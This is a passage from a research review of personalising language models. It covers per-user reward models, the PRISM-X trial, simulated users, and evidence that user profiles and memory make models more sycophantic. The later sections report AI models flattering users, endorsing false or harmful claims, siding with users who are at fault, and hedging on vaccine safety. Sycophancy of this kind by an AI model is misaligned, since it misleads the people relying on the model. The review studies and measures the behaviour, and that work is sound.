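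| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| P-GenRM, averaging many evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

Ryan and colleagues found that the pooled model easily beat the methods that learn a representation of each user. The comparison isn't quite fair to those methods, because the pooled model could also train on the data that the filters removed. Adding personas to the pooled model changed its accuracy by less than the margins of error, which were more than five points for Chatbot Arena and nearly two for PRISM.

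P-GenRM, which writes a new description of the user for every question, beat the pooled model. But its written reasoning and extra training could also have made it better at judging responses for any user.

Zhang and colleagues also report a test that comes closer to isolating the user's contribution. When P-GenRM relied only on the histories of similar people, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena, and it also fell on PRISM, as described earlier. This is some of the best evidence that a person's own choices contain useful information, since even similar people's histories were a poor substitute. But that information may not be about taste, because earlier choices also show what someone tends to ask about, which could help a model judge new responses.

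The same paper also reports a simpler experiment in which the Llama model is not trained. It predicted 52.6% of the PRISM choices without any information about the user and 56.2% when given the user's past choices. Some of this gain may come from seeing what PRISM raters generally like. Giving the model another user's choices instead would show how much.

### Stated needs in Personalized RewardBench

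*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a separate test with a confusingly similar name, gives the most impressive results but measures something else. It starts with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each has a rubric, a short list of things the answer should cover, based on needs the user had stated. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. The benchmark labels the first answer "chosen", although the user never chose between them.

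The best model in the test, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the labelled answer 72–76% of the time without a profile or rubric, depending on the subject, and 98–99% of the time with both. Ma and colleagues treat the gap of more than 20 points as the part of the task that is personal.

The near-perfect score shows that a model can recognise which of two answers meets a list of requirements, at least when the same model wrote the answers to meet or avoid them, but not that it can work out those requirements from someone's past choices. In one example, the user had a problem at work and the rubric asked for advice on communicating with a supervisor. That need relates to one question, and the same person may not want such advice next time. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a user's tastes carry over from one question to another.

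The 72–76% without a profile is not evidence of personalisation either. Ma and colleagues attribute it to an overlap between personal needs and what most people would want, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor. Human annotators also rated the "chosen" answers somewhat higher on general quality. On questions about society and culture, for example, helpfulness averaged 4.97 out of 5 for the chosen answers and 4.30 for the rejected ones.

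Inferring the needs was much harder than using them. Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by training another model to predict the rubric from the history and giving that prediction to the reward model. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the accuracy without a profile, but accuracy remained far below 98%.

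Stated wishes can help predict real choices too, though much less. On a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues found that o3 predicted 62.4% of choices correctly without information about the user. Adding the instructions participants had written for an ideal AI model raised this to 64.2%, and combining those with the participants' ratings of different qualities and an inferred persona raised it to 66.2%. Participants wrote their instructions before seeing any of the responses, so the gain can't come from requirements written for that particular question.

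### Other results from real raters

Knowing the rater helps more with predicting scores than with predicting choices. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, to convert a pooled model's reward into a score on that person's scale:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset measures whether someone gives high or low scores overall, and the slope measures how far apart they place good and bad responses. Raj shrank both numbers towards the population average. This reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

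Accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred was 68.34% both with and without the personal offsets and slopes. It could hardly have changed, because adding the same offset to both rewards, or multiplying both by the same positive slope, doesn't change which is higher. Much of the improvement in predicting scores remained when Raj scrambled the rewards, so it came largely from knowing who rates generously. Generosity in rating is a lasting difference between people, but it gives a developer no reason to show them different responses.

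Other studies of real raters found small gains or none. Dong and colleagues compared personalisation methods on the five people who had made the most judgements of Reddit summaries. One method did worse than the others, which performed about as well as a model that ignored the rater. The majority verdict matched each person's own choice 81–87% of the time, which left little to personalise. The same methods differed widely in performance on synthetic users with opposite tastes. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 raters into two groups and trained a model for each. The group models reached 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model, and all three are too close to chance to support a conclusion.

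### Three readings of the null result

The failure of the per-user terms on PRISM and Community Alignment has three plausible explanations, which predict different results in further tests:

| | More choices from each person | The same questions asked again | A better representation of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is little individual signal | No gain | People disagree with themselves almost as much as with others | No gain |
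| There is too little data per person | A gain that grows with the data | People disagree with themselves less than with others | Little gain without more data |
| The representation misses the signal | No gain | People disagree with themselves less than with others | A gain |

The results for Community Alignment fit well with the idea that raters' choices carry little individual signal. Knowing the rater improved prediction no more for raters with over 200 pairs than for the others, and the directions fitted to these raters were almost identical to the population's. The researchers split 941 raters into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction, 67.0% compared with 67.2%.

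People can differ persistently in their tastes and still usually prefer the same response, so little gain in accuracy from knowing the rater doesn't mean that everyone has the same tastes. Accuracy can't detect such differences, but a measure that also scores how confident each prediction is, such as log-likelihood, could detect them.

**Too little data** is a more convincing explanation for PRISM, where each person made few choices and the planted signal was much simpler than a real taste is likely to be. Participants also judged responses to different prompts, which makes the problem worse and meant that Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use PRISM's original judgements for their method.

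A lack of data explains the result less well for Community Alignment. If that were the only problem, the raters with the most pairs should have started to show a gain, and predictions for new users should have been better with 50 pairs than with 25, but neither happened. However, 225 pairs come from only about 75 choices on many subjects, and the shared features in the main test came from only 200 people. More raters might reveal other features.

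Results from Chatbot Arena give some support to this reading. Ryan and colleagues' method became about 0.8 percentage points more accurate with each additional choice it could use, up to 15. The method gives a language model written descriptions and examples, which may make better use of a few choices than fitting numerical weights does. Some of the improvement could again come from learning what users like in general.

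Eldagla and colleagues used the numbers that Skywork computes for each response. Skywork was trained on pooled preferences to produce one score for everybody, which put little pressure on it to preserve differences that matter only to some people, such as whether a condolence sounds formal. Reward Basis Decomposition also gives each person fixed weights, which can't easily capture tastes that change with context.

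Neither planted test rules this out, because both used tastes that Skywork's numbers were certain to contain. In the PRISM test, the researchers added the taste directly to those numbers, and in the synthetic population they used the numbers to calculate which response each user preferred. If this third reading is right, P-GenRM should do better, as it did, because it works from the text itself and adapts its criteria to the question. To confirm the reading, researchers would need to show that P-GenRM loses its advantage over a pooled model when given a stranger's history, with its training and method of reasoning unchanged.

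The readings can all be partly true, and the answer may differ between the two datasets. Retesting Community Alignment's raters would be the most informative next step, because the result wouldn't depend on any reward model. If there were almost no persistent disagreement among raters, neither more data nor a better representation would help much. All of this concerns choices between existing responses, whereas live trials, such as the one Kirk and colleagues ran in PRISM-X, test whether people like the new responses a fitted model writes.

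## What happened when people tried models fitted to them

People preferred a model tuned on many raters' preferences to the generic model it came from, but fitting it to each person made little further difference. This is the main result of PRISM-X, a trial in which 530 PRISM participants returned in September 2025 to try models tuned on the PRISM ratings from about two years earlier.

### Four models, compared blind

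Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to compare four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after ordinary DPO training on all the PRISM judgements.
- The personal model learned from the same judgements through P-DPO, with personal tokens mixed from ten shared sequences, so only ten weights belonged to each participant.
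- The prompted model was an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its system prompt.

The researchers randomly assigned one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. The description of the person either gave only demographic details or also included their own instructions from 2023 and a profile GPT-4o had written from their PRISM conversations.

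Participants completed four rounds, each on a different topic: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four models side by side, and picked their favourite. The models appeared in random order under labels such as "Model A". Participants then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

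### How much the personal part added

After one reply, participants chose the personal model in 31.8% of rounds, the pooled model in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. Random choice would give each 25%. Both tuned models also beat the generic model on every later measure, and the advantage was about the same for emotional wellbeing as for the topics in the training data. The gap between the two tuned models was much smaller:

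| Measure | Personal vs generic | Pooled vs generic | Personal vs pooled | p-value, personal vs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being first choice after one reply | × 1.46 | × 1.31 | × 1.12 | 0.054 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | × 1.70 | × 1.60 | × 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.78 | +4.33 | +1.46 | 0.035 |
| Weekly payment | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | +$0.10 | 0.052 |

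The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if participants had no real preference between the two models, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Only the rating gap has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and its margin of error puts it between about 0.1 and 2.8 points. All four measures favour the personal model, but they come from the same people judging the same conversations, so they aren't independent evidence. In the full rankings, participants placed the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time.

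The rating gap also depends on how the researchers handled technical errors. In 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply, most often with the pooled model. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The personal model leads by 4.0 points with no correction for errors, and by 1.46 points in the main analysis, which adjusts for them. Removing every round with an error instead gives a lead of 0.7 points, and removing every participant who saw an error gives 0.4, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The first-choice result is steadier, because the odds still favour the personal model by a factor of 1.12 or 1.13 after the same exclusions.

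Length explains much of the tuned models' advantage over the others. All four models were told to write about 50 words, but first replies averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. When length was adjusted for, the pooled model was no more likely than the generic model to be the first choice (× 1.02), while the personal model kept a small advantage (× 1.14).

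Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal tokens therefore capture tastes beyond a liking for long replies. The first choices support this more than the later measures do. With length held constant, both tuned models had the same odds of ranking first, 1.19 times those of the generic model, and the gap in ratings halved to 0.7 points. These later adjustments are hard to interpret, though, because people talk longer to a model they like. If total length is partly a result of preference, adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

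Participants weren't good at telling which model had information about them. After the first reply they also picked the model that felt most personalised, which was their favourite in 79% of rounds. The pooled model, which had no information about them, had 1.51 times the generic model's odds of being picked as most personalised, while the prompted model, which had a description of them, had 0.80 times the generic model's odds.

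The prompted model's poor results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would perform, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. Much of the drop in ratings also seems to come from the larger Llama model. On average, participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter version about 52. They rated the prompted 8-billion-parameter version about 58, close to the 59 they gave the generic model, which was the same small model without a description.

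### More specific, but also more flattering

To find out how tuning had changed the models' behaviour, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant flattery and excessive agreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. They then estimated how participants' ratings varied with each trait when the other traits and the length stayed the same:

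| Trait | Change after tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | About 0 | About 0 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Participants rated the tuned models about 6.9 points higher than the untuned ones. If these associations were causal, sycophancy would account for roughly a sixth of that advantage and specificity for roughly a third. They may not be causal, since a reply that agrees with someone may also be better in ways the four scores don't measure.

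This analysis compares both tuned models with both untuned ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The personal model had the highest average scores for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but judging from the published averages, the pooled model scored only about 0.1 points lower on each. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from training on what PRISM participants rewarded as a group, rather than from fitting the model to individuals.

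Sycophancy also built up slightly during conversations with the tuned models. When a model's reply was one point more sycophantic, the user's next message was about 0.06 points more sycophantic, and when the user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's reply was 0.15 points more so.

To study longer use, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. For each person, the model received either summaries of their earlier conversations, a summary of a survey they had filled in, or no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the model, and their views of its competence and usefulness, changed more through repeated use than through personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Without the group that had no personalisation,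 the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with the effects of repeated use.

### Stable wishes and unstable choices

Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions each had written in 2023 for an ideal AI model, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% since then. When offered the chance to edit their instructions, 47% did, changing about 120 characters on average.

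The 92% may overstate how stable these wishes are, because people easily endorse what they are told they chose, as in Wu's experiment with swapped responses. A harder test would have participants write new instructions before seeing the old ones.

Judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants ranked the four models and then rated them in the same session, but their highest-rated model was the one they had ranked first in only 68.8% of rounds, compared with 25% expected by chance. They were judging the same conversations both times and their tastes had little time to change, but ranking and rating are different tasks, so this isn't test–retest agreement. The model they spoke to first or wrote to most was their declared favourite even less often, in only about 30–39% of cases.

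People's wishes can be stable even when their choices between replies are not. Many of the instructions asked for accuracy, politeness or a lack of bias. If all four replies have these qualities, someone who wants them has no reason to prefer one reply, and a small detail may decide the choice.

A wish can also be constant but weak. Suppose someone always wants brief answers, and brevity adds 0.4 to a reply's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they will choose the briefer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. If shown the same pair twice, they will make the same choice only 52% of the time. Each choice looks almost random, although the wish never changes. The chance that they pick the briefer reply more than half the time is 79% over 15 such choices and 97% over 100.

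Other wishes conflict. A person may want replies to be both brief and warm, but care more about warmth when writing about a bereavement and more about brevity when asking about a train.

Most people also share many of these preferences. Few want false or rude answers, so a pooled model can learn to avoid them. This may be one reason personal tuning added so little.

Participants were most comfortable with personalisation based on information they had given deliberately. On a scale from 0 to 100 combining usefulness, comfort and a sense of control, they scored written instructions at about 76 and ratings of responses at 73. Full chat history, which the major assistants now use, scored 64, followed by demographic details at 61, psychological characteristics at 50 and facial expressions or eye movements at 36. Ratings are more specific than written instructions, but noisier.

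### Why the personal model may have gained so little

The personal tokens were trained on few judgements per person, the judgements were old, and the training went through the data only once. Participants had also been judging models from 2023, so someone who often marked down replies for a fault that Llama 3.1 no longer has would have given little information about what they wanted in 2025.

Pooled training can also do some personalising, because people reveal things about themselves in what they ask. Suppose religious participants often wrote about prayer and preferred replies that mentioned faith. A pooled model could learn to mention faith whenever a message mentions prayer, and so please those users without being given their identities. Kirk and colleagues note that if participants returned to the same topics in the same style, the pooled model may already have been partly fitted to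 them. Personal tokens should matter more for a message such as "I'm struggling with a loss", which gives no hint of the writer's beliefs.

The trial also tested only one personalisation method of this kind, on one small model. A larger model might do better with the same data. A method that gives each person more than ten weights might too, although more weights would make it easier to fit noise.

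The small gap may also not reflect individual taste at all. Besides using information about the user, P-DPO trains extra tokens and uses every preference pair twice, which DPO does not. Nobody in the trial tried the personal model with another participant's tokens, or with P-DPO's generic tokens. If people had liked those versions just as much, that would have shown that the advantage came from the training method.

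An earlier and much smaller trial has a similar gap in its design. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 15 comparisons each, fitted their method, PReF, to these choices, and tested it on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. But PReF works by altering GPT-4o's response, and the volunteers never saw a version altered to suit the average volunteer. If most of them liked more detail, for example, adding detail for everyone might also have beaten the original.

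### Simulated users

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so researchers often test personalisation on users simulated by language models. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their demographic details, description of their values and instructions for an ideal AI model. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

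The simulation worked well at the group level. Estimates of the four models' popularity from simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from human rankings. But a high correlation was easier to reach because there were only four models, with large differences between most of them. In the closest comparison, the version of the simulation that read the human conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while people ranked the personal one higher.

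At the level of individuals, the simulation did much worse. The last column uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other:

| Source of the ranking | Matches the participant's top model | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
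| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The 32.3% is not evidence of insight into individuals, because participants ranked the personal model first in roughly a third of rounds, and always naming that model would have done as well. Comparing the 32.3% with the participants' own consistency is a little unfair, since GPT-4o was judging different conversations and a real person might also have changed their favourite after a different conversation. The same comparison for the 40.1% doesn't have this problem.

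A simulation can match a group's preferences but get its members' preferences wrong, because errors about individuals can cancel out. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time. Human participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. Since the order was random, every model benefited from GPT-4o's bias equally often, and the group ranking held up. But in any single round, the bias could easily outweigh the information GPT-4o had about the person.

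In conversation, simulated users also flattered the models more than real participants did, repeated details from their profiles, and favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income. Some real participants raised abortion or recent news, which the simulated users avoided or didn't know about. The models gave simulated users more sycophantic and opinionated replies, so tests with simulated users can wrongly predict how a model will treat real ones.

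Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six language models' predictions of survey answers in 12 countries with the real answers. Disagreement between the models helped to identify unreliable predictions, but it couldn't reveal errors they all shared. Shared errors had less effect on estimates of the difference between two groups, because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out.

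Models are not reliably accurate even for groups. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a benchmark built from 20 datasets on which the best models scored about 41 out of 100 for matching groups of people. It also cites a study in which a simple classifier based on word frequencies predicted reactions to social media posts better than models with personas did.

Even a correct group ranking would not show what each person prefers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that for most users, a ranking of language models based on their own choices had almost nothing in common with the overall ranking. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since a ranking based on one person's few choices would be unreliable even if everyone had the same tastes.

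This is a serious problem for methods tested only on simulated people. If a method always picked a participant's favourite of four models, a simulated judge that agreed with the participant 40% of the time would mark it wrong 60% of the time. A test can also make a method look better than it is when the same simulator supplies both the training feedback and the verdict. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, a language model plays users with written profiles and then judges the results using the same profiles. Success in such a test shows that a method can learn a written description from feedback, but real people's tastes may be less consistent than any description. The researchers also found that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were too unreliable to play either role in the harder tests, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

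P-DPO did better in simulation than with people. When Li and colleagues tested it on PRISM with simulated judgements, it beat ordinary DPO in 65% of comparisons for one set of 70 users, but in only 51% for another set of 20. With real participants, it also won 51% of comparisons. Simulation may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two studies trained different models, and GPT-4o's simulated rankings in PRISM-X showed no large advantage for the personal model either.

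Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with only a simple prompt, so newer simulators may do better. The researchers recommend randomising the order of responses, starting conversations from current news, and adjusting simulators to write more like people. For personalisation, a developer would also need to check a simulator against the choices of the people it simulates.

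## When fitting a user becomes sycophancy

In PRISM-X, training on participants' ratings made a model more specific but also more sycophantic. Users may like both changes, so you can't tell from their approval whether a model fits them well or just pleases them.

### What can change from one user to another

A model can adapt an answer's form, such as its length, tone and examples, without changing its claims. For example, it can explain inflation quite differently to an accountant and a teenager while being correct in both cases.

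A model can also adapt to a user's goals and circumstances. Ibuprofen may be fine for one person's headache but a bad idea for someone with kidney disease, so the two should get different advice.

A model that changes what it presents as true or wise to fit a user may be sycophantic, depending on its reason for the change. Kidney disease affects what ibuprofen does to a person, so a model that changes its advice for a user with the disease is using evidence about the question. A model that defers to a user's belief that ibuprofen is harmless is only repeating what the user already thinks, because the belief doesn't change the drug's effects. In matters of taste, the user's liking is the evidence, so someone who loves heavy metal should get heavy metal recommendations.

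Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. They treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, which their main measure doesn't count, so a model that disagreed with everyone would do well on that measure. A reply can also be sycophantic without explicitly agreeing, for example by leaving out a serious concern or presenting a settled question as open.

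### Doctrine, encouragement and a false medical belief

Suppose a user whose profile says they are Catholic asks what happens after death. The profile shows which tradition's teaching is probably most relevant, and the model can explain that teaching in its own terms. "Catholics believe in purgatory" is true whoever asks. But if the model told this user that purgatory exists and told an atheist that it doesn't, its claims about the world would depend on who was asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims based on faith or values separately, and think a model should engage with them respectfully without validating or challenging them. The label applies only where empirical evidence is the wrong way to judge a claim, so it wouldn't cover a doctrine that the Earth is a few thousand years old.

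A beginner who shares a first short story and wants encouragement is a harder case, because encouragement affects what the model leaves out as well as its tone. The model can reasonably praise what works and mention only the most important fault, since a list of twenty might make the person give up. It shouldn't call the story ready for publication if it isn't. If the user plans to leave their job to write full time, the same omissions become sycophantic, because the user is relying on the assessment to make a risky decision. Whether users should be able to ask for flattery outright depends on the limits developers set.

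In the third case, a profile records that the user believes vaccines cause autism, and the user asks which vaccinations a one-year-old needs. The belief shouldn't change the schedule the model gives or make its answer vaguer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example of a sycophantic reply that never endorses the link but calls the science "complex and still debated". A good reply might still use the profile to add a correction, explaining that the original study was fraudulent and that its publisher retracted it.

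### Memory profiles and personal advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how real users' chat histories affect sycophancy. Over two weeks, 38 American students made an average of 90 queries each to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In every case, the forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

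A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made this judgement, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
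|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1's results show that a profile doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, although the model sided with users in 41% of replies even without one. Llama 4 Scout's result is less reassuring, because Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may have been bad at building profiles.

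A profile contains less information than the conversations it comes from, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from that of the profile's contents.

Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Unrelated, machine-generated conversations of the same length as the students' histories also raised sycophancy when used in their place, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is about as much as the real histories added.

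The students also rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities. More accurate descriptions were not associated with more agreement. In a second experiment, the same two models explained American policy issues. Conversation history alone made no significant difference to how closely an explanation matched a student's politics, but the match improved when the model understood those politics better. For each step up in understanding, the match rose by 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Unlike taking someone's side in a quarrel, reflecting their politics requires a model to know something about them.

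### A profile placed next to the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users, which gave them more control. A language model wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of particular personas, each meant to get an assistant to validate a false, harmful or distorted claim. They then tested 14 models with different material placed before the message. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with the message alone. The long conversations each had about 32,000 tokens.

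| Material before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The persona's own one-paragraph profile | +6.97 points |
| A very different persona's profile | +0.35 points (not significant) |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The persona's own long conversation | +1.70 points |
| A very different persona's long conversation | +2.2 points |
| Own profile, then the maths and science conversation | +2.42 points |
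| Own profile, then own conversation | +3.53 points |

Adding the persona's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Judging from the published breakdown, the average rate without a profile was about 22%, so a seven-point rise means roughly a third more sycophantic replies. The rise was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) and medium-stakes ones (6.94). Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who invited it.

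These rates probably overstate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. Preferences are clearer in the synthetic profiles than they tend to be in real ones, and the messages were written to provoke agreement. The automated grader was also stricter than people. It matched the human majority on 275 of 299 replies, and it called the other 24 sycophantic when the majority did not. The grader's strictness matters less for the comparison between conditions, since the same grader scored them all.

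The gap between the persona's own profile and a stranger's shows that a profile has more effect when it fits the message, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about what this person wants from an assistant. The researchers wrote each message around a feature of the persona, such as a professional qualification or a political identity, that would make disagreement awkward. If someone uses their experience as a nurse to support a dubious claim about money, a profile that lists "nurse" backs up their story, while one that lists "retired farmer" contradicts it.

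Other results from the same study suggest that the models were not fitting their answers to individuals. A stranger's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the persona's own did. The researchers also scored how strongly each profile suggested that the persona wanted agreement rather than criticism. Models that saw the profile agreed no more often with personas who wanted agreement than with those who wanted criticism. This analysis was not planned in advance, but a model that fitted individuals should have treated these personas differently.

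### Memory systems and OP-Bench

Assistants with long histories often search a store of memories and add only what seems relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four such memory systems and without memory, using 1,700 questions built around 20 users. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2–61.1%. Over half of the questions test for repetitive answers and another quarter test for irrelevant personal references, so the score doesn't measure sycophancy alone. In another study, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that GDP resembles crime statistics, which is clumsy but not sycophantic.

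The other 400 questions do concern sycophancy. Some contain a factual error, some invite the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dispute, and some refer to a past event or conversation that the user has made up. A score of 100 means the model always resisted:

| What the model should resist | GPT-4o-mini, no memory | GPT-4o-mini, with memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with memory |
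|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 81 | 38–44 | 89 | 56–62 |
| Taking the user's side | 83 | 43–51 | 88 | 56–67 |
| Invented memories | 68 | 22–27 | 26 | 14–17 |

In the last row, models with a memory store were more likely to go along with a false claim that something had happened. This is surprising because having one should make it easier to notice that it hadn't.

Relevance and accuracy don't make a memory safe either. *Memadapter* (2026) reports a test in which adding only accurate, highly relevant memories reduced accuracy on the task from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that memories pointing to a wrong answer, as in the vaccine example, also led models away from correct answers to factual questions.

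### Siding with whoever is asking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked more directly at whether sycophancy depends on who the user is. They tested 13 models on profiles with ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and a stated preference. They then took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic replies and reran them under 20 personalisation conditions. In 57.8% of cases, at least three-quarters of the personas triggered sycophancy on the same query. Sycophancy was specific to a profile in only 5.5% of cases, meaning that no more than a quarter of the personas triggered it. The other 36.7% were mixed.

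A second experiment seems to contradict this, because it showed that the profile's contents mattered. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, so that a user who had favoured option A now favoured B, 94.8% of the replies switched sides.

Both results make sense if the model tends to side with whoever is asking and takes their opinion from the profile. Such a model would be sycophantic towards almost every persona and would change sides whenever the stated preference changed.

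This explanation also fits the other studies. Unrelated conversations and strangers' conversations can increase agreement because they strengthen the general tendency, perhaps by making the exchange feel more like a friendly chat. A matching profile has a larger effect because it also makes the user's position clearer or more credible. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the user's question. This could partly explain a profile's influence, though attention scores don't prove what caused an answer.

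The 57.8% figure needs careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues selected queries that had already produced sycophancy, and some might have done so without any profile. For example, with no profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with users who were clearly at fault.

A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that personalisation has worked. A model can read "prefers A" in a profile and argue for A without having learned anything that distinguishes this user from others who prefer A. To show that the model had learned something about the individual, a developer would need to test it on questions that nobody wrote with that user in mind, and find that the user's own profile led to better answers than another person's.

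### How much comes from preference data

A common explanation for the general tendency is that raters reward agreement and models learn to provide it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three preference datasets, using an automated grader to score how far each response validated the user's claims. They then compared how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one:

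| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters preferred agreement, but not strongly, and often for good reason. When the user's factual claim was valid, this preference was about 14 points in both HH and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or other people, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have preferred agreement more because they were judging answers to their own messages.

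Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. However, they didn't train a model on any of these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy a preference of this size would produce. Training can exaggerate a small but consistent advantage, and it can also overgeneralise. A model trained on many valid claims followed by approving responses may learn that approval is rewarded whether or not the claim is valid.

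The researchers did run a training experiment on a different source of feedback, AI judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained one copy of a small Llama model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

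Inappropriate agreement averaged 37.9% with neutral instructions, 39.9% when the judge favoured the value, and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. Favouring these values therefore added only about two points. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can make a model more sycophantic, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

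None of these figures can be compared directly with the seven points that a matched profile added. The preference-data figures describe which responses people chose, while the profile figure describes how trained models behaved. The study therefore doesn't show how much sycophancy comes from each of preference data, AI judges and profiles.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

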